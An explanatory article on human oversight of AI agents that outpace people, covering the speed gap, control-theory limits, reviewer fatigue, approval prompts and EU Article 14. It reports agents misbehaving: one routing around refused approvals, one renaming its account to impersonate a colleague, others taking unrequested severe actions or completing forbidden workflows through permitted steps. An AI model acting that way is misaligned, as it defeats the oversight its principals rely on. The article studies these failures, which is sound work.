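# Human oversight of AI agents that act faster than people

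## How AI agents outpace the people responsible for them

Human oversight of AI agents means monitoring, correcting and sometimes stopping AI systems that carry out long tasks on someone's behalf. Unlike a chatbot, an agent runs in a loop. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) describes a language model that plans a step, acts through its software tools, observes the result and begins again. An agent's principal is the person or group it acts for and who has authority over it. Principal and agent make decisions jointly when the outcome depends on choices by both. The principal typically sets the goal and some limits, and the agent decides the many smaller matters left open.

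AI agents act without a person commanding each step, which makes them useful but also lets them get far ahead of the people responsible for the result. The speed gap is the difference between how fast an agent acts and how fast those people can understand and judge what it does.

A mathematical project from September 2026 shows how much work AI agents can do in a few days. The American company OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which had been open for about 90 years and asks whether the equations of fluid flow can break down. The proof shows that they can, because a fluid that starts at rest can reach unlimited speed in a finite time under a smooth outside force. About 10,000 agents worked on the problem for about 88 hours, according to Live Science's *'Why would you ruin your career?'*. That is 880,000 agent-hours, or 440 working years at 2,000 hours a year. This is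 an upper estimate, because OpenAI moved agents over from other problems partway through.

OpenAI's own account, *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), records what people decided during those 88 hours. Staff assigned some groups of agents to prove that the equations always behave and others to prove that they can fail. After about 50 hours, a group of nearly 100 agents solved a related problem about the Euler equations, which leave out viscosity. Staff then shifted agents to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler result. They switched to a further trained version of the model when one became available, and they used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to collect useful findings from each group and pass them to the others. These choices were consequential, but they were few and concerned whole groups of agents. OpenAI reports that it monitored and isolated the agents throughout,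 but nobody could have read everything they wrote.

### Where the speed gap comes from

Part of the gap comes from the speed of a single agent. The agents in the Navier–Stokes work produced about 130 billion tokens, each averaging about three quarters of an English word. If all 10,000 agents had run from start to finish, each would have written about 41 tokens a second, or about 1,850 words a minute. That is nearly eight times as fast as a person reads, at perhaps 240 words a minute. The agents were probably faster still, because not all of them ran the whole time.

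Eight people could at least read the text as fast as one agent produces it. But the project ran so many agents in parallel that one person would need more than 3,000 working years to read their full output. The agents also sent one another 2.7 million messages, and reading only those, at ten seconds each, would take nearly four working years. Work at this scale is not especially expensive. Live Science reports that OpenAI representatives put the price of a similar effort for a customer at $15 million. That is about $17 per agent-hour, using the upper estimate of hours.

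Hiring more reviewers doesn't improve oversight in proportion to their number, because agents that work together build on one another's results, and a reviewer who sees only one agent's share may miss where an error came from. Reid and colleagues list oversight that reaches capacity before people can intervene among the failures of multi-agent systems. Oversight becomes harder still when agents start agents of their own, a case that *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) singles out in its discussion of oversight at superhuman speed and scale.

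The rest of the gap would persist even with one slow agent, because its work can be hard to understand. The mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge had been using AI on the forced version of the Euler problem. They could verify their proof with Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step of an argument. But Buckmaster found the English explanation that came with the proof barely readable, Scientific American reports, and the two began working through it step by step to write a version other researchers could follow.

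People could now check a result without understanding it. The Straits Times' *What AI means for the fate of mathematics* (2026) quotes the mathematician Terence Tao's related complaint that the Navier–Stokes problem is solved, but people missed the lessons and insights they would have gained on the way.

Mathematics is a favourable case because Lean can check whether a proof is correct before anyone understands it. Most agent work has no such test. Legal work, for example, needs a qualified practitioner to assess it, as Reid and colleagues point out. An agent's records may not help much either. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes them as long, dense and scattered across components that can change or disappear. Even a simple question, such as why an agent chose a particular tool, can be impossible to answer in practice.

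A simple product shows how the parts combine. Suppose that N agents each take r actions a minute, and that a person needs u minutes to understand a situation and d minutes to decide what to do about it. By the time the decision arrives, the agents have taken

A = N × r × (u + d)

further actions. With ten agents, 20 actions a minute each, eight minutes to understand and four to decide, A is 2,400. A summary that cuts the eight minutes to one brings A down to 1,000. Even a perfect summary, which the person grasps at once, leaves 800, because the four minutes of deciding remain. Not all of these actions need be at risk. If the agents are busy with unrelated tasks, most of them would stand whatever the person decides; if each step builds on the one before, the person may have to throw out nearly everything.

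*RELIC* (Du, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes three successive attempts to fit a person into a software-writing organisation made up of AI agents. In the first design, the person was just another member and had to make sense of task lists, review states and working rules in a form that suited the agents. The second added a secretary, itself an AI agent, which took on delegated work, but the person still saw most of the organisation's internal workings. In the third, the secretary stood between the person and the organisation. It summarised the organisation's activity, raised matters that needed human judgement and provided the underlying evidence on request.

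Four members of the author team, none of whom had helped design or build the system or its interfaces, tried the second design and then the third. The third was consistently easier to follow, but it did not help them decide faster. While they read a summary or considered an approval, other agents kept working, and sometimes an agent with enough authority settled the matter before the person answered. Du and colleagues call the difficulty of reading the organisation's state a representation mismatch, and the difference in pace a temporal mismatch.

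The interface also had a pause control, which stopped all activity while the operator thought. This let the operator keep up, but it meant that an otherwise autonomous organisation repeatedly had to wait for a person.

The four insiders' impressions and the walkthroughs are evidence that a person can understand a situation well and still be too late, since a few clear instances are enough to show that this can happen. They can't show how much time a good summary saves, because the insiders gave only impressions and the walkthroughs don't include timings.

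### Norbert Wiener's early statement of the problem

Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), described the difficulty in a lecture in December 1959. *Science* published the lecture the following May as *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960), which already contains much of the later argument.

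Wiener grants that people can perhaps, in principle, come to understand the elements of any machine's behaviour sooner or later, but this does not mean they can do so in less time than the machine takes to act. Machines need not be more intelligent than people for this to matter, since they are already faster and more precise over a limited range of tasks. Human criticism of a machine may therefore have no effect until long after it is relevant. Wiener compares this to driving a car, which may hit the wall before the driver has seen the danger and reacted.

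A person who has the power to stop a machine must also know when to stop it. Wiener compares someone who lacks this knowledge to a patient whose muscles and motor nerves are sound but who cannot stand up because he cannot feel the position of his limbs. In his practical example, the owner of a bottle factory programmed for maximum output may go bankrupt with a stock of unsalable bottles before learning that production should have stopped six months earlier.

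The owner of the bottle factory is ruined because the news arrives late, even though the factory isn't especially fast. The example therefore also applies to an agent working at an ordinary pace, which can get ahead of the person responsible for it if that person checks on it only twice a year.

Wiener concludes that people and fast machines work on two time scales that do not "gear together" without serious difficulty. If nobody can interfere once the machine has started acting, the purpose put into it had better be the one its makers really want. His evidence in 1960 was thin, consisting mainly of draughts-playing programs that could beat their programmer after 10 to 20 hours of play and learning, along with analogy and fable. But his reasoning about delay does not depend on those programs, and the Relic walkthroughs reproduced it on a small scale. His account of control is weaker because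 he mostly pictures a person reacting in time, while people who delegate work also set limits before it starts and correct mistakes after it ends.

### Decisions before, during and after the work

The usual terms for oversight describe a person's position relative to the agent's loop. "Human in the loop" is the oldest and loosest. Mitchell and colleagues trace it to several traditions: in aviation the person is there to prevent unintended harm, in the debate on autonomous weapons to authorise consequential actions, and in machine learning to supply feedback for further training. For agents, it generally means that the agent stops at certain actions and waits for a person's answer. A human *on* the loop watches the agent work and can step in. In batch review, a person reviews a set of finished actions at once.

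The speed gap causes a different problem in each arrangement. With a human in the loop, the agent has to wait for the person, and a queue builds up. With a human on the loop, the agent doesn't wait, so it keeps acting between a fault and the person's reaction to it. With batch review, errors stand until the next review, and by then other work may depend on them.

An agent that takes thousands of steps cannot stop for approval at each one, so the people responsible for it have to choose which steps need a human decision. It makes sense to base that choice on how much harm an action can do, how sensitive it is and whether anyone can reverse it. They can also relax the requirements as the agent proves reliable, and use other AI systems to help check its actions. These measures don't guarantee effective oversight, which requires someone with the information, time, ability and authority to change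 an outcome while it can still be changed.

A hotel group might use an agent to buy food, linen and cleaning supplies from six in the evening, when the purchasing manager goes home, until eight in the morning. The agent compares prices, writes to suppliers and places orders. At one action every three seconds, it takes 16,800 actions a night, of which perhaps 300 are orders.

| Decision | When the manager makes it | Reason |
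|---|---|---|
| Budget, approved suppliers, largest single order, most stock to hold | Beforehand | The manager already knows enough, and a limit works at the agent's own speed |
| A first order from an unknown supplier, or a contract with no right to cancel | During the night, by telephone | The facts emerge only overnight, and nobody can undo the result in the morning |
| Routine orders within the limits | Afterwards, as a batch | Suppliers accept cancellations until noon |
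| Whether the limits themselves are right | Afterwards, over several weeks | One night's orders show too little |

Whether a manager should decide something in advance, review it in the morning or be called during the night depends mostly on whether the manager could have known enough before leaving and whether anyone can still reverse the action at eight the next morning. Both depend partly on the company's arrangements. If the company negotiates a right to cancel until noon, for example, the manager can review in the morning a decision that would otherwise have required a call at 2 a.m. Some actions allow no such arrangement. *Regulating AI Agents* warns that it may be impossible to roll back an agent's actions when they are consequential and irreversible, so the manager has to decide on these beforehand or take the call.

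Decisions that people must make during the night are the most burdensome, so the company should keep them few. The manager may be asleep, or may need half an hour to find out who the unknown supplier is. The agent needs a standing instruction for when nobody answers. The simplest is to skip that order and continue with the rest, though the company will sometimes miss a good price that expires at midnight.

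In the morning, reading all 16,800 actions at ten seconds each would take the manager almost 47 hours. The manager reads only the 300 orders instead, which takes an hour and 40 minutes at 20 seconds each. The manager could easily miss a bad assumption behind the orders, such as an outdated forecast of how many guests are coming. Each order would look reasonable by itself, but together they would leave the group with too much stock, like the warehouse full of bottles in Wiener's example. The stock limit that the manager set before going home prevents this by blocking orders that would exceed it.

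## Whether people can oversee what they cannot keep up with

The hotel manager who reads 300 orders each morning is part of the process but may not be able to prevent a bad outcome. To oversee effectively, a reviewer needs information, time, ability, authority and an outcome that can still be changed. A reviewer who lacks any of these is not a real safeguard, though they may appear as one on an organisation chart.

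In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) start from the purpose of oversight, which they take to be reducing risk. They define oversight as effective if and only if the people overseeing a system have causal power over it or its effects, epistemic access (enough knowledge of the situation they are deciding about), self-control and fitting intentions. Most of this definition overlaps with the five conditions.

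| Condition | How the hotel manager could lack it | Nearest term in Sterz and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Information | The log lists every action but not the guest forecast behind the orders | Epistemic access |
| Time | A warning arrives ten seconds before the order goes out | Epistemic access, and in extreme cases causal power |
| Ability | The manager is exhausted, or knows nothing about linen prices | Self-control, epistemic access |
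| Authority | The manager can flag an order, but only the finance director can cancel it | Causal power |
| An outcome still open | The kitchen has already cooked the fish | Causal power |

The table leaves out fitting intentions because a person can meet all five of its conditions and still not care. Sterz and colleagues give the example of a racist who oversees a university admissions system and overrides it whenever it ranks people of colour highly. They also warn of pseudo-options, such as a stop button that doesn't work or an objection that nobody considers.

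Taking away people's real choices may also make them feel they know less. In the drone crash experiment in *Don't blame me* (2026), participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable than those who had one, and they saw a weaker link between their own conduct and the crash.

How effective oversight needs to be depends on what is at stake. A university's admissions committee may only need to be able to disregard an AI's recommendation, while a worker beside a factory robot needs a way to stop it.

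### The argument that oversight of fast agents is nominal

A sceptic can argue that no arrangement meets these conditions once the agent is fast enough:

1. Overseeing an agent requires judging what it does.
2. Judging takes a person time.
3. The agent acts in less time than that.
4. So human oversight of a fast agent is nominal.

If oversight requires judging every action before the next one, the argument is sound, and it rules out live supervision of an agent that acts every three seconds. But each premise also has a weaker reading, on which the conclusion doesn't follow.

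Judging takes time, but how much varies widely. Sterz and colleagues describe an overseer who sees a robot about to injure a worker and hits the stop button by reflex. They count this as a real decision and as effective oversight, because the overseer understood the danger and knew what to do about it. A machine can also do part of the judging, as Lean does when it checks proofs. Neither reflexes nor machine checking helps much in judging whether a contract is wise.

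Oversight of a fast agent depends on how long a mistake takes to do harm, which may be much longer than the agent takes to act. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, traced where the errors began in 95 failed runs of six multi-agent systems. The median fault entered 18% of the way through the run, and the median gap before a visible symptom was 67% of the run. In 72% of the runs, evidence against the error was available before the failure, though the agents usually ignored it. A person who checked during that interval would often have found something to act on.

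A language model produced these figures by reading the logs, and they cover only failed runs. They are fractions of a run, so in a ten-minute run the typical gap is under seven minutes.

A visible symptom can also come long after the harm. Wang and colleagues describe an agent in a simulated company that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code. The agent renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else and spent its remaining 81 turns waiting for a reply. A supervisor would have had time to notice the waiting, but the name change took effect in the user directory at once.

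The sceptic is therefore right about actions that do immediate and lasting harm, but only sometimes right about other actions. The weakest premise in the sceptic's argument is that overseeing an agent requires judging what it does, because a person might judge something other than its individual actions.

### How much correction a fast process needs

Two results from control theory show why it is hard for a person to correct a process while it is running. The older is the law of requisite variety, which the British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby formulated in the 1950s. As Telukunta, Lilis and Baron (2026) summarise it in *The CASE Framework*, a regulator can keep something within bounds only if its responses are as varied as the disturbances it has to absorb.

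Suppose a regulator, such as a human overseer, has R responses to D possible disturbances, and two different disturbances met with the same response always lead to different outcomes. Some response must then serve for at least D/R disturbances, so at least D/R different outcomes remain possible. For example, if an agent can go wrong in 64 ways and its overseer can only let it continue, pause it, stop it or undo its actions, at least 16 outcomes remain possible. The overseer would need 64 responses to bring about the same good outcome every time.

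Telukunta and colleagues turn this into a test for human oversight. The variety a person can handle, multiplied by the gain from supporting tools, must at least equal the peak variety of the agents' behaviour. They conclude that human oversight without such tools fails structurally. But the test is hard to carry out because, by their own account, agents can act in more ways than any test suite can list.

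Ashby's counting also assumes that one response to different disturbances gives different outcomes. A cut-off switch breaks that assumption, because it stops all further orders whether the purchasing agent is ordering too much fish or paying a fraudster. A few blunt responses can therefore prevent many different harms, but they can't get the work done properly.

The other result, the data-rate theorem, brings in speed. Suppose that a deviation x grows by a factor a at each step, while a controller applies a correction u and a random disturbance w comes on top:

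x(next) = a × x + u + w

Let L be the width of the range within which the controller knows the deviation to lie. A message of R bits can tell 2^R cases apart, so it narrows the range to L / 2^R. The next step stretches this by a, and the disturbance adds its own width, W:

L(next) = a × L / 2^R + W

The range stays bounded only if a / 2^R is less than one, so R must exceed the base-2 logarithm of a. If the deviation doubles at each step, R must be more than one bit. At exactly one bit, the range still widens by W every step, while at two bits it settles at 2W.

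Sekhar Tatikonda and Sanjoy Mitter extended the theorem to systems with several deviations at once, according to *Rate-cost tradeoffs in control* (2016). In these systems, the requirements of all the growing deviations add up. In *Stabilizability of stochastic linear systems with finite feedback data rates*, Nair and Evans (2005) studied the rate below which no method of coding and control can stabilise the system. They found that the same threshold holds even when disturbances have no upper limit, provided the aim is to keep the average squared deviation bounded.

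Suppose an agent takes 20 actions a minute and its error doubles every ten actions. Its overseer must then supply more than two bits of correction a minute. A yes or no carries at most one bit, so the overseer must give more than two well-informed answers a minute, or more than 20 for ten such agents whose errors grow independently. A clearer dashboard can help a person get closer to the required rate but can't lower it.

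The error can still grow large above the threshold. If the person needs 12 minutes to understand and decide, as in the earlier example, by then the error has doubled 24 times, to almost 17 million times its original size.

Real errors seldom grow like that for long, and many don't grow at all. A wrong order for towels doesn't cause further wrong orders, and the theorem sets no minimum rate where deviations die out by themselves. The proof for linear systems also doesn't automatically apply to an agent. *Invariance Properties of Controlled Stochastic Nonlinear Systems under Information Constraints* (2019) reports the same threshold for nonlinear systems, but that result is about keeping them at a point of balance. The theorem is best read as a warning about work in which each step builds on the last.

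It also doesn't specify where the correction comes from. Limits, such as the hotel's cap on stock, provide some of it automatically, so a person has to provide only the rest.

### Governing policies and limits instead of single actions

The natural reply to the sceptic is that people can govern an agent by setting its policies and limits. The hotel manager who can't judge 16,800 actions a night can still decide how much stock the group should hold, and has more than three seconds to do so.

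Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, define control in a way that fits this reply, as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. Control exists at several levels, and someone who loses it at a lower level may keep it at a higher one. The manager has no control over which supplier the agent writes to at 3 a.m. but may still control what the group spends on food.

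Writing down a limit is not enough to keep control at the higher level. Chin and colleagues require that the person can keep setting and changing goals; that a working loop senses what is happening, decides and intervenes; that the system has enough variety to cope with disturbances; and that the goals of its parts fit together. A limit that made sense in March may be far too generous by May if nobody notices that guest numbers have fallen.

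The study of failed runs gives this reply some support. In 56 of the 95 runs, Wang and colleagues place the fault in a plan or policy that the agent would have repeated if someone had restored its earlier state, so a person who examined the plan would have been looking in the right place. Governing by policy gives the overseer more time but requires more foresight, since the limits may miss errors that no one anticipated. Plans can also be hard to judge.

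*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), by the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven, grew out of the debate on autonomous weapons and sets two conditions for such control. The tracking condition requires the whole system, including its human and organisational parts, to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it and to the relevant facts of its surroundings. The tracing condition requires that an outcome can be traced back to at least one person, in design or use, who understands what the system can do and appreciates their own moral responsibility for its effects.

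Neither condition requires anyone to watch the agent. The hotel's agent tracks the manager's reasons if it would buy less fish when bookings fell and, if the manager cares how suppliers treat their workers, would refuse a bargain from one that mistreats them. It can do this while the manager is asleep. Someone who presses "approve" every three seconds without understanding the orders has very little control, despite being constantly involved.

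Tracking without live supervision may be enough for control over a particular night's work, if the agent responds to the right reasons. It is hard to find out whether it does, because tracking depends on what the agent would do in other circumstances, and tests before deployment cover only some of them. People's reasons also change, and the agent can't act on a reason the manager acquires on Tuesday until somebody passes it on.

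The tracing condition retains part of the sceptic's demand, since it requires a person to understand the system well enough to answer for it. The person can gain that understanding at a human pace, before or after the system acts. The account therefore rebuts the claim that oversight has to be live, but it does not resolve the worry that people may misjudge the evidence even with plenty of time.

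### Confident reviewers who missed the fault

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, tested people who did have time. Their 36 participants, mostly programmers of intermediate skill, each completed six short tasks in which a coding agent wrote a Python function. The agent's code was correct in two of the tasks. In another two, it had a fault that made the supplied checks fail, and a comment explained the problem. In the remaining two, it had a silent defect, a fault that the checks didn't catch. The researchers told participants at the outset that the checks covered only basic functions.

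Participants could read and edit the code, run their own examples, question the agent and take as long as they liked before handing over the result. They had the information and the authority, and they could still change the outcome. Even so, they fixed only 28 of the 71 silent defects with usable results. In 34 of the 43 failures, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at four or five out of five.

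In 65 of the 71 cases, participants did at least one check beyond the compulsory one, so carelessness is not a good explanation. Their choice of checks mattered more. In one task the agent had to total a member's charges, and its code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Testing a charge followed by an equal refund would expose this error, because the balance should be zero. Rerunning the supplied example would not, and neither would a sensible test of cancelled charges.

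Dissanayake and colleagues followed each case through these stages. In 40 cases, participants examined risks related to the task's requirements, and in 35 they produced evidence that could reveal the defect. They recognised the defect in 30 of those 35 and fixed it in 26. Two more defects were fixed in other ways. In five cases, the participant misread evidence of the defect that was on the screen.

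Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they missed it. Some of the difference may be time spent on the repair. Still, judging a single function carefully seems to take roughly 11 minutes, and an agent can write many functions in that time.

A visible failure seemed to make people more alert, but not for long. People fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, so it is suggestive at best.

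The success rate also depended on the defect, ranging from 8% in one task to 75% in another, and a different set of defects could have produced a very different total. One participant admitted trying less hard because the stakes felt low. On the other hand, the agent's first attempt was faulty in two thirds of the tasks. People who supervise a much more reliable agent have less reason to stay suspicious, so the study may overstate how well they would do.

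The result is an unexpected problem for the sceptic's argument because oversight failed without any speed gap. Slowing an agent down would therefore not be enough to make its overseer effective. The overseer also needs to know what could be wrong and which observation would reveal it.

### How overseeing agents wears down the overseer

That kind of knowledge depends on skill. In the same study, self-rated beginners fixed 17% of silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, though the beginner and advanced groups had only six and seven members. If supervising agents erodes this skill, oversight will get worse the more people rely on it.

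The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge identified this problem in her 1983 paper on industrial automation, *Ironies of Automation*. Automation takes over routine work and leaves the operator to supervise it and step in when it fails. But operators maintain their skills and their sense of what the system is doing through routine work, so better automation leaves them less prepared for the rare, difficult cases they still have to handle.

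Mitchell and colleagues apply this to AI agents and sum it up as "oversight degrades the overseer". A person who delegates the work has fewer chances to look for evidence, consider alternatives and practise the underlying task. Newcomers may never acquire the skill. In the research they review, some experienced developers treated a coding agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. Participants in *Looks Fine to Me* also made the second mistake.

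They also describe how the damage can spread to the agents. Developers use people's approvals to train and evaluate AI systems. A tired overseer tends to approve whatever reads fluently, so training on those approvals rewards confident, easily skimmed summaries, which make the next overseer even less critical.

One objection is that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues answer that a search engine returns documents for a person to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions across a plan that is already under way. That difference might make adapting harder, but it doesn't show that people will fail to adapt. Dissanayake and colleagues found some improvement within a single session. After participants saw how their first three solutions had done, they fixed 51% of the silent defects in the next round, up from 28%. They didn't check more often, but more of them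 recognised the defect. Their confidence hardly changed.

Although others expect better explanations and logs to solve the problem, Mitchell and colleagues consider them necessary but not sufficient. They point out that people need the capacities under threat in order to use these tools, and that an explanation can be wrong or entrench a first impression. They also reject the idea that better-aligned agents will make oversight unnecessary, because that would require advances nobody has yet demonstrated.

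Their case for a lasting decline is plausible but not established. Much of the evidence concerns related activities. The finding of reduced brain connectivity, for instance, comes from people who wrote essays with a language model. The claim that people who supervise agents for months lose skill in the same way is an inference. In the 36-person study, experience with agentic tools made no detectable difference to the number of defects people fixed, but a sample of that size could easily miss a moderate effect in either direction.

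Several remedies Mitchell and colleagues propose would be worth having even if the decline proved small. Overseers can write down their own view before they see the agent's, regularly do some of the work without AI, and rotate between tasks. Employers can plant known errors in an agent's output and count how many the reviewer catches, which measures oversight directly instead of relying on people's confidence. Mitchell and colleagues caution that such monitoring is workplace surveillance and that employers could misuse the data.

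### What Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Oversight is meant to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and the measures must suit the system's risks, autonomy and context.

The European Commission's *Article 14* requires AI systems to support human oversight as far as is appropriate and proportionate. Overseers must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, monitor it, and interpret its output correctly. They must also be able to disregard or reverse that output and halt the system in a safe state. The system must help them stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on what a machine produces. For remote biometric identification, at least two competent people must separately confirm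 a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions in areas such as law enforcement and border control.

Article 14 does not apply yet. It was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed this to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those that form part of products, as the Council of the EU's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) sets out. According to the amending law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), compliance had become more burdensome than expected because of delays in technical standards and in setting up national authorities.

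Sterz and colleagues find most of their own conditions in Article 14. The powers to override and stop correspond to causal power, and the requirements to understand and interpret correspond to epistemic access. Sterz and colleagues criticise the article's list as a loose collection that ranges from a concrete stop button to a vague proper understanding of limitations. The list also mentions the system's output but not its input, which an overseer may need just as much. In the hotel, that input would be the outdated guest forecast.

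Article 14 of the EU AI Act does not specify how quickly a person must be able to understand a problem and act on it. A provider may build limits into the system as an oversight measure, which leaves room for governing by policy, but people must still be able to monitor the system and intervene. *Regulating AI Agents* describes this approach as poorly suited to systems meant to work largely without people.

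Many agents will fall outside Article 14, which covers only high-risk systems. A system is high-risk only if it is a regulated product or a safety component of one, or if its intended use falls within one of eight listed areas, such as education or the administration of justice. An agent that buys food and linen for a hotel group would probably not qualify, no matter how many orders it placed in a night.

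## Approving actions one at a time

The hotel's purchasing agent may fall outside Article 14, but a cautious company could still make it ask before every order. This is per-action approval, a strict way of keeping a human in the loop. The agent's software shows a person a prompt describing one action, and goes ahead only if the person agrees. The person has the authority to stop the action before it happens, but may lack the information, time or ability to judge it, depending on the prompt and how many prompts they have already answered.

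Refusing an approval request blocks only the action in that request. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a software practitioner describes refusing several requests from an agent, which then continued by another route. The practitioner could no longer tell whether the agent respected the boundary.

### Schulman's leash

John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, outlined the most demanding version of per-action approval in his short December 2023 talk *Keeping Humans in the Loop* (Schulman, 2023).

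Schulman worries that companies run by AI would operate much faster than those run by people, even if the AI did what its makers intended. Competition would then push people to hand over more and more decisions, perhaps in armies and governments too. He proposes building capable systems with a limit on their autonomy, which he calls a leash. Before any consequential action, the AI must get approval from a person who understands the reasons for it and its costs and benefits, so just pressing "Okay" isn't enough. The AI might have to teach the person the background and even quiz them to check that they understood. Somebody must also define "consequential". Schulman suggests transactions above a certain value and decisions that significantly affect a person, such as firing them.

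The hotel's agent would have to explain who an unknown supplier is, why the usual one won't do and what happens if the goods never arrive. If reviewing each explanation took 11 minutes, about as long as participants in *Looks Fine to Me* spent on a function when they caught its defect, approving one night's 300 orders would take 55 hours. Requiring approval for every consequential action is therefore workable only if few actions count as consequential.

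Schulman calls the idea deeply flawed. It slows everything down, so people would be under pressure to drop it. He considers regulation a more serious problem, since every occupation would have a reason to lobby for rules that stop AI from doing its work, and society could then lose many of the benefits of AI. His example is the New York subway, which he says still has conductors because their union lobbied for them. He does think developers could start building a leash with existing techniques, and that it would already be useful when an assistant is about to spend money or give a password to another site.

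The system seeking approval also gives the lesson and sets the quiz, so a person could answer every question correctly and still not know about a fact that the AI left out or never noticed. The leash also depends on the agent choosing to pause, so it fails when the agent doesn't recognise an action as consequential. For example, the agent that renamed its own account "Alex Turner" would probably not have asked for approval.

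### How people answer approval prompts

Claude Code, a coding agent from the American company Anthropic, can prompt the user for approval before it runs a command. Users approve 97% of these prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). That rate doesn't prove that users are careless, because most commands are harmless. Users reject 39% of Claude Code's plans, which Anthropic takes as a sign that they examine plans more closely than commands. But people can also reject a plan because they prefer another design, so the two figures don't measure the same thing.

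Sixty-two percent of users have avoided permission prompts, either by using a mode that skips all permission checks or by clicking "don't ask again" for shell commands, the typed instructions that control a computer. A quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks off.

To measure what people miss, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. They worked on code in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not for what. Partway through each session, one approval prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only the text had changed, so approving it did no harm. The testers rejected 143 of the 1,053 planted commands, or 13.6%. Anthropic's automated reviewer, auto mode, is a separate AI system that checks an agent's actions at the agent's speed. It blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%.

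| | Auto mode blocked the command | Auto mode allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected the command | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode's catch rate stayed flat. Fatigue or habit would explain the decline, but the testers who reached 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest from the start.

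Anthropic was studying its own product, and it published the study when it made that product the default. The testers had no code of their own to lose. Each saw only one planted command, so the study measures how often a group of people catches a danger but not how reliable any one of them is. The danger was also visible in the commands themselves, and a reviewer that does well on those may do worse on actions that are harmful only in context. Anthropic still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the systems that a live service runs on.

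The company also had a model grade the harm in real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Of the sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a severe harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those with auto mode. Auto mode was still optional at the time, so the people who used it may have differed in other ways. By November 2026, interactive sessions on every Claude Code plan started in auto mode, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026).

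Reviewers of finished code show a similar drift. In *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026), 400 people repeatedly reviewed AI agents' contributions to public software projects over seven months. They approved 28% of these contributions in the first tenth of their reviews and 42% in the last tenth, while their comments on specific lines fell by 22%. Approval of human-written code in the same projects went down, so general leniency is an unlikely explanation. But Yu and colleagues did not measure the quality of the agents' code, and if it improved, some of the reviewers' extra trust was justified.

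### What a prompt leaves out

Review sometimes fails because the prompt doesn't show what an action will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 incident reports and finds that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had allowed the agent to act without asking. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not its effect on the user's files. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it permits whatever code the script contains.

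An action can also be harmless by itself and still complete something the user has forbidden. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who tells an agent to send an auditor only the summary totals of some invoices. The agent copies the raw invoice data into a file, and several steps later it asks to send that file to the auditor. The user has approved the recipient and the file name is unremarkable, so nothing in the approval prompt shows that sending the file would break the user's instruction.

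Hossain and colleagues had 80 volunteers judge 12 requests each, half of them unsafe. With a bare prompt, the volunteers approved 55% of the unsafe requests. This fell to 43% when the prompt gave the exact details of the action, and to 33% when it added the user's original instruction and a log of earlier steps. A fourth version combined the same facts into one statement of the action's consequences, and approval fell to 24%. With a sample this small, the difference between the last two versions could be due to chance.

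The assembled statement made volunteers slower and somewhat warier, even of legitimate requests. Their median decision took 33 seconds, compared with 16 for the bare prompt, and they refused 14% of the legitimate requests instead of 8%. Half of the requests they saw were unsafe, which gave them good reason to be suspicious. People who see one dangerous request in a thousand would probably miss a larger share of them. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), a new, clearer interface helped people find an agent's errors faster and made them more confident, but had no meaningful effect on their accuracy.

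### A model of a tiring reviewer

If people become less careful with each prompt, asking them more often could make an agent less safe. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, explored this in a simulation. A guard program gives each proposed action a risk score, lets it through if the score is low, and otherwise escalates it, which means asking a person. That person is fully reliable for the first C reviews. With every further review they lose two percentage points of reliability, down to a floor of 20%. At review number n, their reliability is

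r(n) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, n − C))

A reviewer with a capacity C of 25 catches every danger up to the 25th review, 60% of dangers at the 45th, and 20% from the 65th onwards.

Dangerous actions get through either because the guard doesn't escalate them or because a tired reviewer approves them. Escalating more actions reduces the first kind of miss but increases the second. Turan ran the model on 125 actions by coding agents, most of them chosen to be hard to judge.

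| Reviewer's capacity | Safest share of actions to escalate | Dangers that get through at that share | Dangers that get through if the guard escalates everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 reviews | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 reviews | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 reviews | 72% | 22% | 39% |

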